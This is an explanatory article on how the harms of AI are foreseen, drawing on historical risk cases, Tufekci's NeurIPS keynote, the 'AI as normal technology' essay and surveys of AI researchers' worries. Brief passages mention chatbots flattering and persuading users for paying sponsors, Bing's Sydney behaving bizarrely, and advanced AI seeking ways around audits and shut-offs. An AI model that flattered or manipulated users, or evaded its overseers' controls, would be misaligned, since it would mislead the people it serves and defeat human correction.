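# Public and expert views of AI's negative consequences, and how well they identify them

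## What it means to identify a harm in advance

Risk identification means finding and naming the ways a technology could cause harm, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad those harms are. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners have drawn up many lists of harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, from fake videos and lost jobs to human extinction, but they disagree about which deserve attention. Some critics doubt the lists altogether, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argues that people in the debate fear the wrong things. Judging such a claim requires a standard for what counts as having identified a harm in advance. Most of the thinking about that standard comes from older subjects: chemicals, cars, sewers and epidemic planning.

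### Naming a risk, estimating it, acting on it

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) lists three questions behind any risk assessment: what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm it would do. Identifying a harm in advance means answering only the first. The other two call for estimates, and someone must then decide what to do.

In a 2018 briefing for Britain's new health secretary, officials covered all of this in a few lines. They named pandemic influenza as a risk and estimated a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year (the 20th century had three) and 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. They also told him that contingency plans existed.

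Any of these steps can fail while the others go well. In Northern Ireland, the health department's risk register for 2018–19 listed the risk that inadequate planning could leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The inquiry heard that the department did too little about this risk before the pandemic because it lacked resources, a failure that better risk identification would not have prevented.

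The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 review of 14 hazards, divides states of knowledge in a similar way. People face risk when they know both the impact and its probability, uncertainty when they know the impact but not the probability, and ignorance when they know neither. One material can fall into several of these categories at once. The first credible warning about asbestos dates from 1898, yet the agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a case of ignorance until 1959. Whether anyone foresaw the danger of asbestos therefore depends on the disease.

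### Three ways to be wrong

A field can omit a harm, name it but give it the wrong weight, or name it but mistake the mechanism.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans, are the standard example of omission. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts that in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The European Environment Agency classes the decades before that warning as ignorance. It concedes that people sometimes could not have foreseen the harm of leaving a technology alone, so an omission is not always somebody's fault. Still, the agency thinks people can act even under ignorance, by being suspicious of chemicals that persist for a long time or build up in living things before anyone can say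 what damage they will do.

Omissions are also the hardest error to measure. A list's completeness is how fully it covers the serious risks. Nobody can identify the missing risks from the list alone, but there are methods for estimating how many there are.

People can also foresee a harm but misjudge its severity. British officials' risk assessments included two scenarios for human infectious disease, pandemic influenza and a newly emerging disease other than influenza. Covid-19 fell under the second. In 2019, officials estimated 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario and 200 in the other. By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That is over a thousand times the estimate for the non-influenza scenario.

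The low figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. In 2013 an expert committee called an outbreak of that kind probable but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still built its scenario on SARS alone. Officials did describe these worst cases as scenarios, not predictions, but planning was still based on the numbers. For a decade, the assessments included the claim that a national plan for SARS existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

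People can recognize a harm but mistake its mechanism, as sanitary reformers did with cholera in Victorian London. They knew that the disease killed people in the poor, undrained, foul-smelling districts. They blamed miasma, the bad air thought to rise from filth, so they built sewers to carry the filth into the Thames, from which much of London drew its drinking water. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) point out in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that the sewers helped to spread the disease. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism*, a history of the sanitary movement, also links the discharge of sewage to the epidemics that returned between 1848 and 1866.

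People who are wrong about what causes a harm can still reduce it. The Romans drained swamps because they thought tiny airborne creatures bred there and caused disease. The draining removed the mosquitoes, and malaria declined. The Romans were lucky, because people choose remedies for the cause they believe in, which may not be the real one. The reformers in London blamed disease on a smell, so they tried to get rid of the smell.

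### Merton on unanticipated consequences

In his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. He insisted that unanticipated consequences may be welcome as well as harmful, and he named five causes of the failure to foresee them.

Ignorance is the obvious reason people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Merton added that staying ignorant is often reasonable, since finding out more takes time and effort that people need for other things. He thought error often comes from habit, when people assume that what worked before will work again without checking whether the circumstances are the same. People can also want the intended result so much that they do not look at the side effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy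 of interest." Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who feel bound to do something do not stop to ask what will follow from it. His example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which led believers to accumulate the wealth that then weakened the ethic.

The remaining cause is self-defeating prediction. People may react to a public forecast about human affairs in ways that make it false, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton gave the example of 19th-century socialists, who predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would sink further into misery. Their preaching encouraged workers to organise, and organised labour slowed the process they had predicted.

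Merton wrote about what people anticipate when they act, but the people who build an AI system are often not the people who warn about it. A company in a hurry may be surprised by an effect that an outside critic described years earlier, and that effect would still be unanticipated in Merton's sense.

Self-defeating predictions also make the historical record misleading. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, under which they phased out CFCs and related substances. *A Focus on Information for Policymakers*, a chapter of an international scientific assessment of the ozone layer, credits the treaty with preventing much higher levels of depletion. Someone who looked only at how much ozone the world eventually lost might conclude that the warnings of 1974 were exaggerated.

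### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described a problem of timing that inventors could not remove by being careful. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and costly. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces his most compact version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

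Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today anyone can see those effects, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

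Collingridge concluded that trying to forecast better was hopeless, and that people should instead prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and keep several options open. Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how serious they would be. The advice is therefore useful only if some prediction is possible. Croy thinks it is, to varying degrees. For example, the electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people who had lived with cars for 80 years could foresee much of its future.

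*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article that draws mostly on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, examines where foresight works well and where it works badly. Regulators have done best when a new product causes harm in a familiar way. A factory may use a new process, for example, but its pollutants still follow known chemistry. Regulators have had more difficulty when the mechanism of harm is itself new, when the harm depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, and when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

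General-purpose AI systems such as chatbots seem to have all three of these features, so people will probably miss more harms from AI than from, say, a new industrial solvent. Some AI harms will also be harder to foresee than others. Cloning a voice to steal money is a kind of fraud that the police already understood, whereas software that pursues a task by means nobody approved has fewer precedents.

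### Four questions to ask of a warning

A fair verdict on an old warning, or on a field that claims to have given one, takes four questions:

1. Was the harm named in advance?
2. Was its mechanism right?
3. Were its scale, victims and timing right?
4. Did anyone act on the warning?

A reasonable threshold for identifying a harm in advance is that the warning was specific enough for someone at the time to have acted differently because of it. Merely mentioning the harm is too weak a test. British officials mentioned an emerging disease other than influenza in 2014, 2016 and 2019, so by that test they foresaw Covid-19. Vague wording makes the test even easier to pass. Scientists were already worried about human damage to the ozone layer a few years before 1974, but they suspected the exhaust of supersonic aircraft, which gave nobody a reason to look at spray cans. Long lists have the same defect,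 since a list that includes everything doesn't help readers decide where to look.

Requiring a forecast to get the exact date right is too strict. Molina and Rowland did not foresee the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985 and which surprised almost everyone. But they correctly identified the substance, the kind of damage and the essential chemistry, which was enough for governments to act on. Genus and Stirling describe responsible innovation, a school of thought whose proponents treat anticipation as exploring possibilities and explicitly not as making predictions. Timing still matters, because predicting a harm forty years too early will draw effort away from nearer ones.

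A forecaster can be right even if nobody acts on the warning. The asbestos warning of 1898 was sound, but industry went on using asbestos for most of a century. One reason this happens, according to the European Environment Agency, is that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term and fall on somebody in particular, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and further off.

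Preventive action also makes it harder to score forecasts that did not come true. If a predicted harm has not happened, the forecaster may have been wrong or early, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented the harm. Anyone who claims that people heeded the warning should be able to name the preventive action, such as the Montreal Protocol in the case of ozone depletion.

### Who "the field" is

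On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization declared that the Covid-19 virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. Many scientists said at the time that airborne transmission was probably important, and they were right. Jimenez and colleagues, including Tufekci, trace the denial to a doctrine about large droplets that had dominated infection control for a century. Some scientists therefore identified the mechanism in time, but governments followed the advice of others who had not.

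The same problem arises with AI, where "the field" covers at least five groups. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and most do not specialize in harms. A smaller group works on safety and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Many in this group worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers in AI ethics and the social sciences study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and other effects on particular groups of people, usually from systems already in use. Safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their employers' models before and after release. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models, focusing on national security and public safety.

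Experts list different harms partly because they see different things. A company team can look at how customers use a product, which outsiders mostly cannot. A sociologist who interviews warehouse workers or benefit claimants hears about harms that no laboratory test would pick up. The groups also disagree about evidence. Someone who studies existential risk has to argue from theory and from experiments on today's models, because the event has not happened and the aim is to prevent it. Many social scientists would rather start from a documented injury to an identifiable person.

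Lists of harms also differ because they serve different purposes. A company's safety team needs risks that it can measure in a model and that would justify holding back a release, so a slow change in how people form friendships fits poorly on its list. A security institute looks for hostile uses because that is its job. An academic can list whatever seems important but has no power to delay a product. People move between these groups, and some belong to two at once, but a harm can still be common knowledge in one group for years and get little attention in another.

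## Zeynep Tufekci's claim that the debate fears the wrong things

On 2 December 2025, Tufekci told AI researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that people were worrying about the wrong things. Nearly 10,000 people attended her keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", according to AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). She gave a version of the talk to radiologists the same week and another in London in June 2026.

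Tufekci argues that optimists and pessimists about AI make the same mistake. Both wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, or for superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Optimists expect it to save humanity, while pessimists expect it to kill everyone. She argues that AI can do great damage before either technology arrives, and even if neither ever does.

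### Horseless carriages and Latin Bibles

Tufekci argues from history that people who work close to a new technology tend to see it as a one-for-one replacement for something they already know. They measure it against the old thing, and because they think about one machine or one user at a time, they miss what happens when millions of people have it.

Her main example is the car. According to Tufekci's AI and Society Lab at Princeton, early enthusiasts spoke of "horseless carriages", compared their speed with a horse's, and promised streets with less manure. Replacing a few thousand horses with cars does make a city cleaner. But once millions of people own cars, they can move to the suburbs, and then they have long commutes, traffic jams, pollution and isolation. Hundreds of millions of cars bring wars over resources and a changing climate. Nobody could have found these effects by studying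 a single car.

Her older example is the printing press. In *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, a report on the talk to radiologists, Klenske (2025) recounts that the Catholic Church expected the press to produce more Latin Bibles and help sell more indulgences. Martin Luther and others instead used it to mass-produce pamphlets in languages ordinary people could read, and the Church split. Yin, who attended the NeurIPS talk, notes in *Invited talk* that Tufekci also took this to show that powerful people assume they will go on controlling a new technology. Her example was the Obama White House in 2012, when Democrats took it for granted that they would always be better at using social media.

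In her abstract on NeurIPS's page *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci writes that the religious wars that followed the printing press killed proportionally more people than all other major wars and pandemics since combined. That is hard to believe of the world as a whole. Yin's notes mention only Germany, where about a third of the population died. The Thirty Years' War also began in 1618, more than a century and a half after Gutenberg's press, and kings and princes had many other reasons to fight. The press may have been necessary for the Reformation without being the main cause of the deaths.

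Tufekci thinks that people who talk about AGI are repeating the horseless-carriage mistake. They picture AI as a human mind on a chip that is slowly getting smarter, and ask when it will overtake human minds. She would rather ask whether AI is good enough for people to use widely. She calls this "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" and thinks it already exists.

### What she fears instead

Many social arrangements work only because something is difficult. An employer could treat a carefully tailored cover letter as a sign of interest because an applicant had time to write only a few. Now anyone can produce a hundred in an afternoon, so the letter is no longer evidence of interest. *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, the home page of the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, adds the examples of a defendant who offers a video as an alibi and a swindler who clones a grandchild's voice.

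Yin's notes list five kinds of proof that Tufekci thinks AI is destroying: proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. Her example of effort is the school essay, which teachers set because writing one teaches a student to think and argue. As she told the radiologists, "The pain is the point." Proof of accuracy suffers because readers can no longer take polished, well-referenced prose as a sign that the writer knew the subject. Proof of sincerity suffers because a chatbot can write warm, flattering sentences in the first person that nobody means.

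Institutions will replace a broken filter with another, which may be worse. If cover letters tell employers nothing, they may go back to hiring through personal connections or from prestigious universities, which would hurt the applicants that an open application process was supposed to help. Some teachers already make students write essays on camera. In Tufekci's most frightening scenario, nobody can trust a video or a document, and people may demand surveillance everywhere so that they can tell what really happened. According to Yin, she wants technologists to prevent this with cryptography, which could let people prove that something is genuine without being watched.

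She also worries about how companies will make money from chatbots. Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, and her lab expects at least some AI companies to copy them, with advertisements, shopping recommendations and sponsored answers. A few corporations would then own chatbots that advise, flatter and befriend billions of people, and could sell the chatbots' power to persuade to whoever pays most. The lab calls this "the current urgent challenge". This concern is partly a forecast about business decisions, whereas cover letters have already lost much of their value.

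Tufekci's lab acknowledges in its summary that many risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", so she objects mostly to how much attention they get. She goes further on jobs. According to King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), a report on the London lecture, she argued that fears of mass unemployment are largely misplaced because AI has struggled even with customer service. That is a prediction, so employment data can count against it.

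### Three claims under one title

Someone who says that we are having the wrong nightmares could mean any of these:

1. Nobody can foresee the social effects of a technology that millions of people use.
2. The prominent debate about AI looks in the wrong place.
3. Some people foresee the harms correctly, but nobody listens to them.

These claims are easy to confuse because they all make the current debate look bad. But if some people foresee the harms correctly, the claim that nobody can is false.

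Tufekci's historical examples are evidence that people close to a technology often focus on the wrong consequences, but they don't show that foresight was impossible. To show that, she would have to look for people who foresaw the suburbs or the Reformation and find none. Still, she sometimes talks as if she held this stronger view, as when she told the radiologists that humans, herself included, have a poor record of predicting the future.

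Tufekci's own career shows that a sociologist could name specific harms from a technology while it was still spreading. NextDraft's *Zeynepotism* quotes a New York Times profile that credits her with arguing in 2013 that Facebook could fuel ethnic cleansing, and warning in 2017 that YouTube's recommendations could radicalize people. These successes come from an admiring profile, and there is no matching list of her misses, so we can't tell from them how often she is right.

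An exchange at NeurIPS also suggests that some people had foreseen the harms on her list. Ingram, in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, retells it from an article by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic. A man in the audience said that he and others already knew about such concerns. Tufekci replied that she mostly heard people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction. In Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the man's objection is about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, but her reply is the same. Reisner thought both of them might be right, because many developers work on tangible problems while public conversation, including what the most prominent developers say, is mostly about imagined ones. If so, people had identified the harms, but public conversation gave them too little attention.

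The conversations Tufekci hears are weak evidence about the debate as a whole, and surveys and counts of research papers would be better. But others have had the same impression. Karpf, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, worried that the signers of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development were focused on the wrong failure mode. An article in Scientific American contrasted a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, with harms that were already happening, such as wage theft through software that some employers use to manage workers. Wage theft is not one of Tufekci's main examples, so people who agree that the debate focuses on the wrong dangers may disagree about which ones it should focus on.

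### What H. G. Wells saw in 1901

The story about cars can be checked against a well-known forecast, *Anticipations* (1901; second edition 1902), which the English novelist H. G. Wells published when motor vehicles were still noisy experiments. Wells made nearly the same complaint about railways that Tufekci makes about cars. He wrote that few people had seen the locomotive as anything but "a cheap substitute for horseflesh". Engineers had put it on tramways built to the width of a horse-drawn cart, and passengers had been sitting in cramped carriages ever since.

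Wells then predicted motor trucks, motor buses and private cars that could travel 300 miles or more in a day. He expected companies to build special wide roads for them, with separate lanes for traffic in opposite directions and bridges where routes crossed. He thought the surface would be good asphalt or, more probably, some quite new material.

He worked out what this would do to cities by assuming that people will spend at most about an hour travelling to work. If they walk, the city can reach about four miles from its centre. Horses extend this to six or eight miles. At 30 miles an hour, the radius becomes 30 miles and the area more than 2,800 square miles. Wells expected the better-off to travel much faster, and concluded that by 2000 a Londoner might choose to live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

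This was an argument about scale, the kind Tufekci says people failed to make. Wells had failed to make it at first too. He admits that he used to predict London's future by extrapolation, assuming that because the population had grown sevenfold in a century, it would go on multiplying and people would live in gigantic tenements. He changed his mind when he asked what had made cities dense. He wrote seven years before 1908, when, according to Collingridge, nobody could have predicted the car's effects on social life.

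But Wells did not see the spread of cities as a harm. He thought the crowding of the 19th-century city was a disaster and moving out would bring "enormous relief". He assumed engineers would soon make engines quiet and free of bad smells. He had only mild doubts about the new landscape, namely its lack of solitude, dull little streets for workers and perhaps too many advertisements. So he described the change and its mechanism very well but gave readers almost no reason to prevent it. Tufekci could fairly reply that this is her point. Even so, a careful writer at the time could work out what the people who failed to foresee the suburbs did not.

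Wells's book was a best-seller, so he doesn't fit the story of the ignored prophet either. But readers had no way of knowing which parts to believe. He thought aircraft would never seriously change transport and submarines would suffocate their crews, and he imagined Londoners stepping between parallel platforms moving at different speeds.

### Telephones and the problem of hindsight

The telephone is another common example of failed foresight. Ingram recalls that people ridiculed it as a useless toy, and that Alexander Graham Bell's assistant thought it might be best for making announcements in factories. Others expected families to use it to listen to news and music. But Bell had business uses in mind, and Wells described a businessman who would bargain, promise and threaten by telephone from his library at home, and need an office less and less. Whether the early forecasters look foolish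 or brilliant therefore depends on which of them are quoted.

A fairer method is to collect the old forecasts first and then check them all. The American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool did this in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He gathered what people had said the telephone would do to society, compared it with what happened, and asked which methods had produced good forecasts. Pool looked for successes as well as failures, which is the important difference from Tufekci's examples. Friedel presents the book as a model for assessing later technologies.

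Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, applied a similar test to a fixed list. According to Coefficient Giving, the list contained 100 predictions for the year 2000 from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book that was a founding text of futurology. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright explains that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. However, these predictions were about what technology would do, and a forecaster can correctly predict cheap computers without knowing how they will affect elections or friendships. The 80% figure therefore doesn't answer Tufekci's claim, which is about social effects.

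Pool was modest about his own forecasts. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) repeats his example of an analyst who gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should predict the third but expect to be wrong, since there is a 0.6 chance that one of the others will happen. An analyst who lists all three, however, has identified what will happen. Tufekci's examples show people making bad single guesses, which doesn't mean their lists of risks were bad.

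Her examples suffer from hindsight in another way. She picks technologies that transformed society and then finds people who did not expect it. There must also have been inventions that people expected to transform society but that did very little. Leaving them out makes it seem that observers always underestimate social upheaval. Wells, an example on the other side, is also hand-picked, so he shows that foresight was possible but not that it was common.

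If nobody could foresee social effects at scale, Tufekci would have no grounds for her own list. She also warns against comparisons with the past, yet she models her fear about chatbots on social media and her fear about surveillance on Orwell's Big Brother. She can resolve these problems by claiming less. Some of the harms she lists are already visible, so she is reporting them rather than predicting them. For the others, she can say that certain questions lead to better forecasts, such as what used to be difficult, who relied on the difficulty, and what they will do when it is gone. Wells reasoned in much this way about distance. On this reading, people can foresee a good deal about AI, and she objects to how they go about it.

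### AI as normal technology

Two other Princeton researchers, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also think talk of superintelligence misleads people, but they trust historical comparisons more than Tufekci does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

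They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because better models change little until somebody turns them into products and people and organizations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The essay describes a similar lag with generative AI, which 40% of American adults used in August 2024 but which accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

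The loss of proof that worries Tufekci could come quickly even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, where organizations may need years to reorganize themselves around AI. A student needs only a few minutes to have an essay written, so teachers can stop trusting essays long before AI's effects appear in the productivity statistics.

They expect harms like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, as well as accidents, misuse and companies cutting corners on safety to beat their competitors. They doubt that anyone can predict much beyond these. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". Developers also miss more immediate problems. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely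 in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

Since surprises are inevitable, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes the measures, which include protecting democratic institutions, building technical and legal capacity for defence, and taking steps that would help however AI turns out. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and say that resilience helps against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Their advice is close to Collingridge's, and it is more useful than the claim that nobody can foresee anything, because it tells people what to do about their ignorance. It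 does not mean waiting for harm before passing any laws. A legal scholar reviewing the essay in Jotwell points out that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

Critics object that AI may not belong in the same category as electricity. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. She thinks the bigger question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Her main objection is that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI must be like earlier technologies. She also thinks it is deeply wrong to regard AI as just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

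The disagreement about control matters most for resilience, because people can recover from many harms and learn from them, but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably go on getting more capable indefinitely, but they believe people can still use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that such controls would hold against a system much more capable than its overseers. The history of cars and printing is little help here, because cars and printing presses could not look for ways around their owners' limits.

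## What 4,260 AI researchers and the public say worries them

Tufekci said she mostly heard people discuss mass unemployment and human extinction, but most AI researchers seem to worry more about other things. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 7% of the answers concerned jobs and 3% existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call the 3% a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

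A better-known series of surveys seems to contradict these findings, mostly because the questions were different. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5% in October 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The two research teams have also criticized each other's methods.

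### How the UCL team found its researchers

Nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so the UCL team made one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language) had 165,226 authors, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

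Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey, which is the 7.6% response rate the paper reports. Only 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people who had also ticked a consent box, about 4% of those invited.

Universities and research organizations employed 77% of the respondents, and industry and the public sector employed the other 23%, so the views of people at the companies that build the most capable systems had little weight in the results. The survey was available only in English. Of the respondents who gave a country, a quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

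The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question by hand, after topic-modelling software proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. The team then discussed these, cut them to 51 and sorted the remaining answers. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

### What the researchers wrote

No worry dominated. These are the most common categories, with a few less common ones for comparison:

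| Category | Share of answers | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
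| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from algorithms |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that these answers treat the technology and its makers as neutral and blame the users. Fewer respondents blamed the technology or the industry, for instance by mentioning profit motives, concentrated power or systems that nobody can explain.

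The percentages depend a good deal on how the team defined its categories and sorted answers into them. The team put one respondent's fear of "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" under malicious use, although it defines that category as harm by criminals or the public. It put another respondent's answer, that AI could be misused "in the wrong hands", under misuse, although this sounds like malice. Fraud had its own category, with 0.9%.

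The choice of categories matters most for the figure that attracted attention, the 3% for existential risk. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. The combined category would be about as large as malicious use, but it would be too broad, since a badly aligned system can do ordinary damage, and one of the answers about advanced AI said only that AGI was the most interesting worry. So 3% is a narrow count of people worried about powerful AI getting out of control and 12% is a generous one, and on either count the great majority named something else.

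Respondents' worries also varied with their views on AGI, their gender and where they worked. The 51% who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name jobs, and almost none of them named damage to the environment. A different mix of respondents would therefore have produced a somewhat different ranking.

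None of the 51 categories is specifically about emotional dependence on chatbots or fake sexual images. The team may have counted answers that mentioned these harms under a broader category, such as general societal impacts. But it made a separate category for the lack of public participation in AI governance, which accounted for only 0.1% of answers, or about four people, so it seems unlikely that many researchers in the summer of 2024 named either harm as their main worry.

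### The same fears as the British public, but not the same hopes

The UCL team also wanted to know whether researchers and the public worry about different things, so they reused questions from a survey of British adults that the Office for National Statistics ran between July and October 2023. In one, respondents chose from a fixed list of ways AI could have a negative impact on people's lives.

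Researchers and the public had the same top three concerns: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the list. Both groups could pick only what the statisticians had thought of, and a list reminds people of dangers they would not have raised themselves. When the same researchers answered in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. A few more probably had cybercrime in mind when they wrote about malicious use, but cybercrime was hardly one of the three things most of them thought of first. Respondents could also tick several items on the list, whereas the open question asked for one.

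The groups disagreed much more about benefits. In the British survey, 36% of adults said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. 28% of the public thought the risks were greater than the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons too precisely, because the researchers were surveyed worldwide in 2024 and the public in Britain in 2023. They found no substantial differences between UK researchers and the rest on any major issue, and a one-year difference in timing is too short to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

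Researchers worry about much the same harms as the public but also expect benefits, so the public's doubts don't seem to come from fearing different harms.

### A median of 5%, then 10%

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers took between 5 and 24 October. All had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal.

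Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited this outcome to the next 100 years, and the third limited it to cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the question about control.

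These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity and so can't be more likely than AI destroying humanity by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine and so raised the numbers.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026) went back to the 2023 data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

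AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The shift in opinion behind the doubled median was probably small. Most people give round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 47% in 2023 among those who got the general question, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions combined. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

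Respondents still disagreed widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that when estimates differ this much, there is no consensus to trust.

### How both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill the internet with convincing lies. She would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, but she might well answer misinformation if UCL asked what worries her most, because she thinks it is much more likely and may have already seen it.

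By the same reasoning, one group can produce both headlines. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at zero, 57 put it at 5% and 3 put it at 50%. The median is 5%. If only the three most alarmed researchers name extinction as their main worry, 3% of the group name it.

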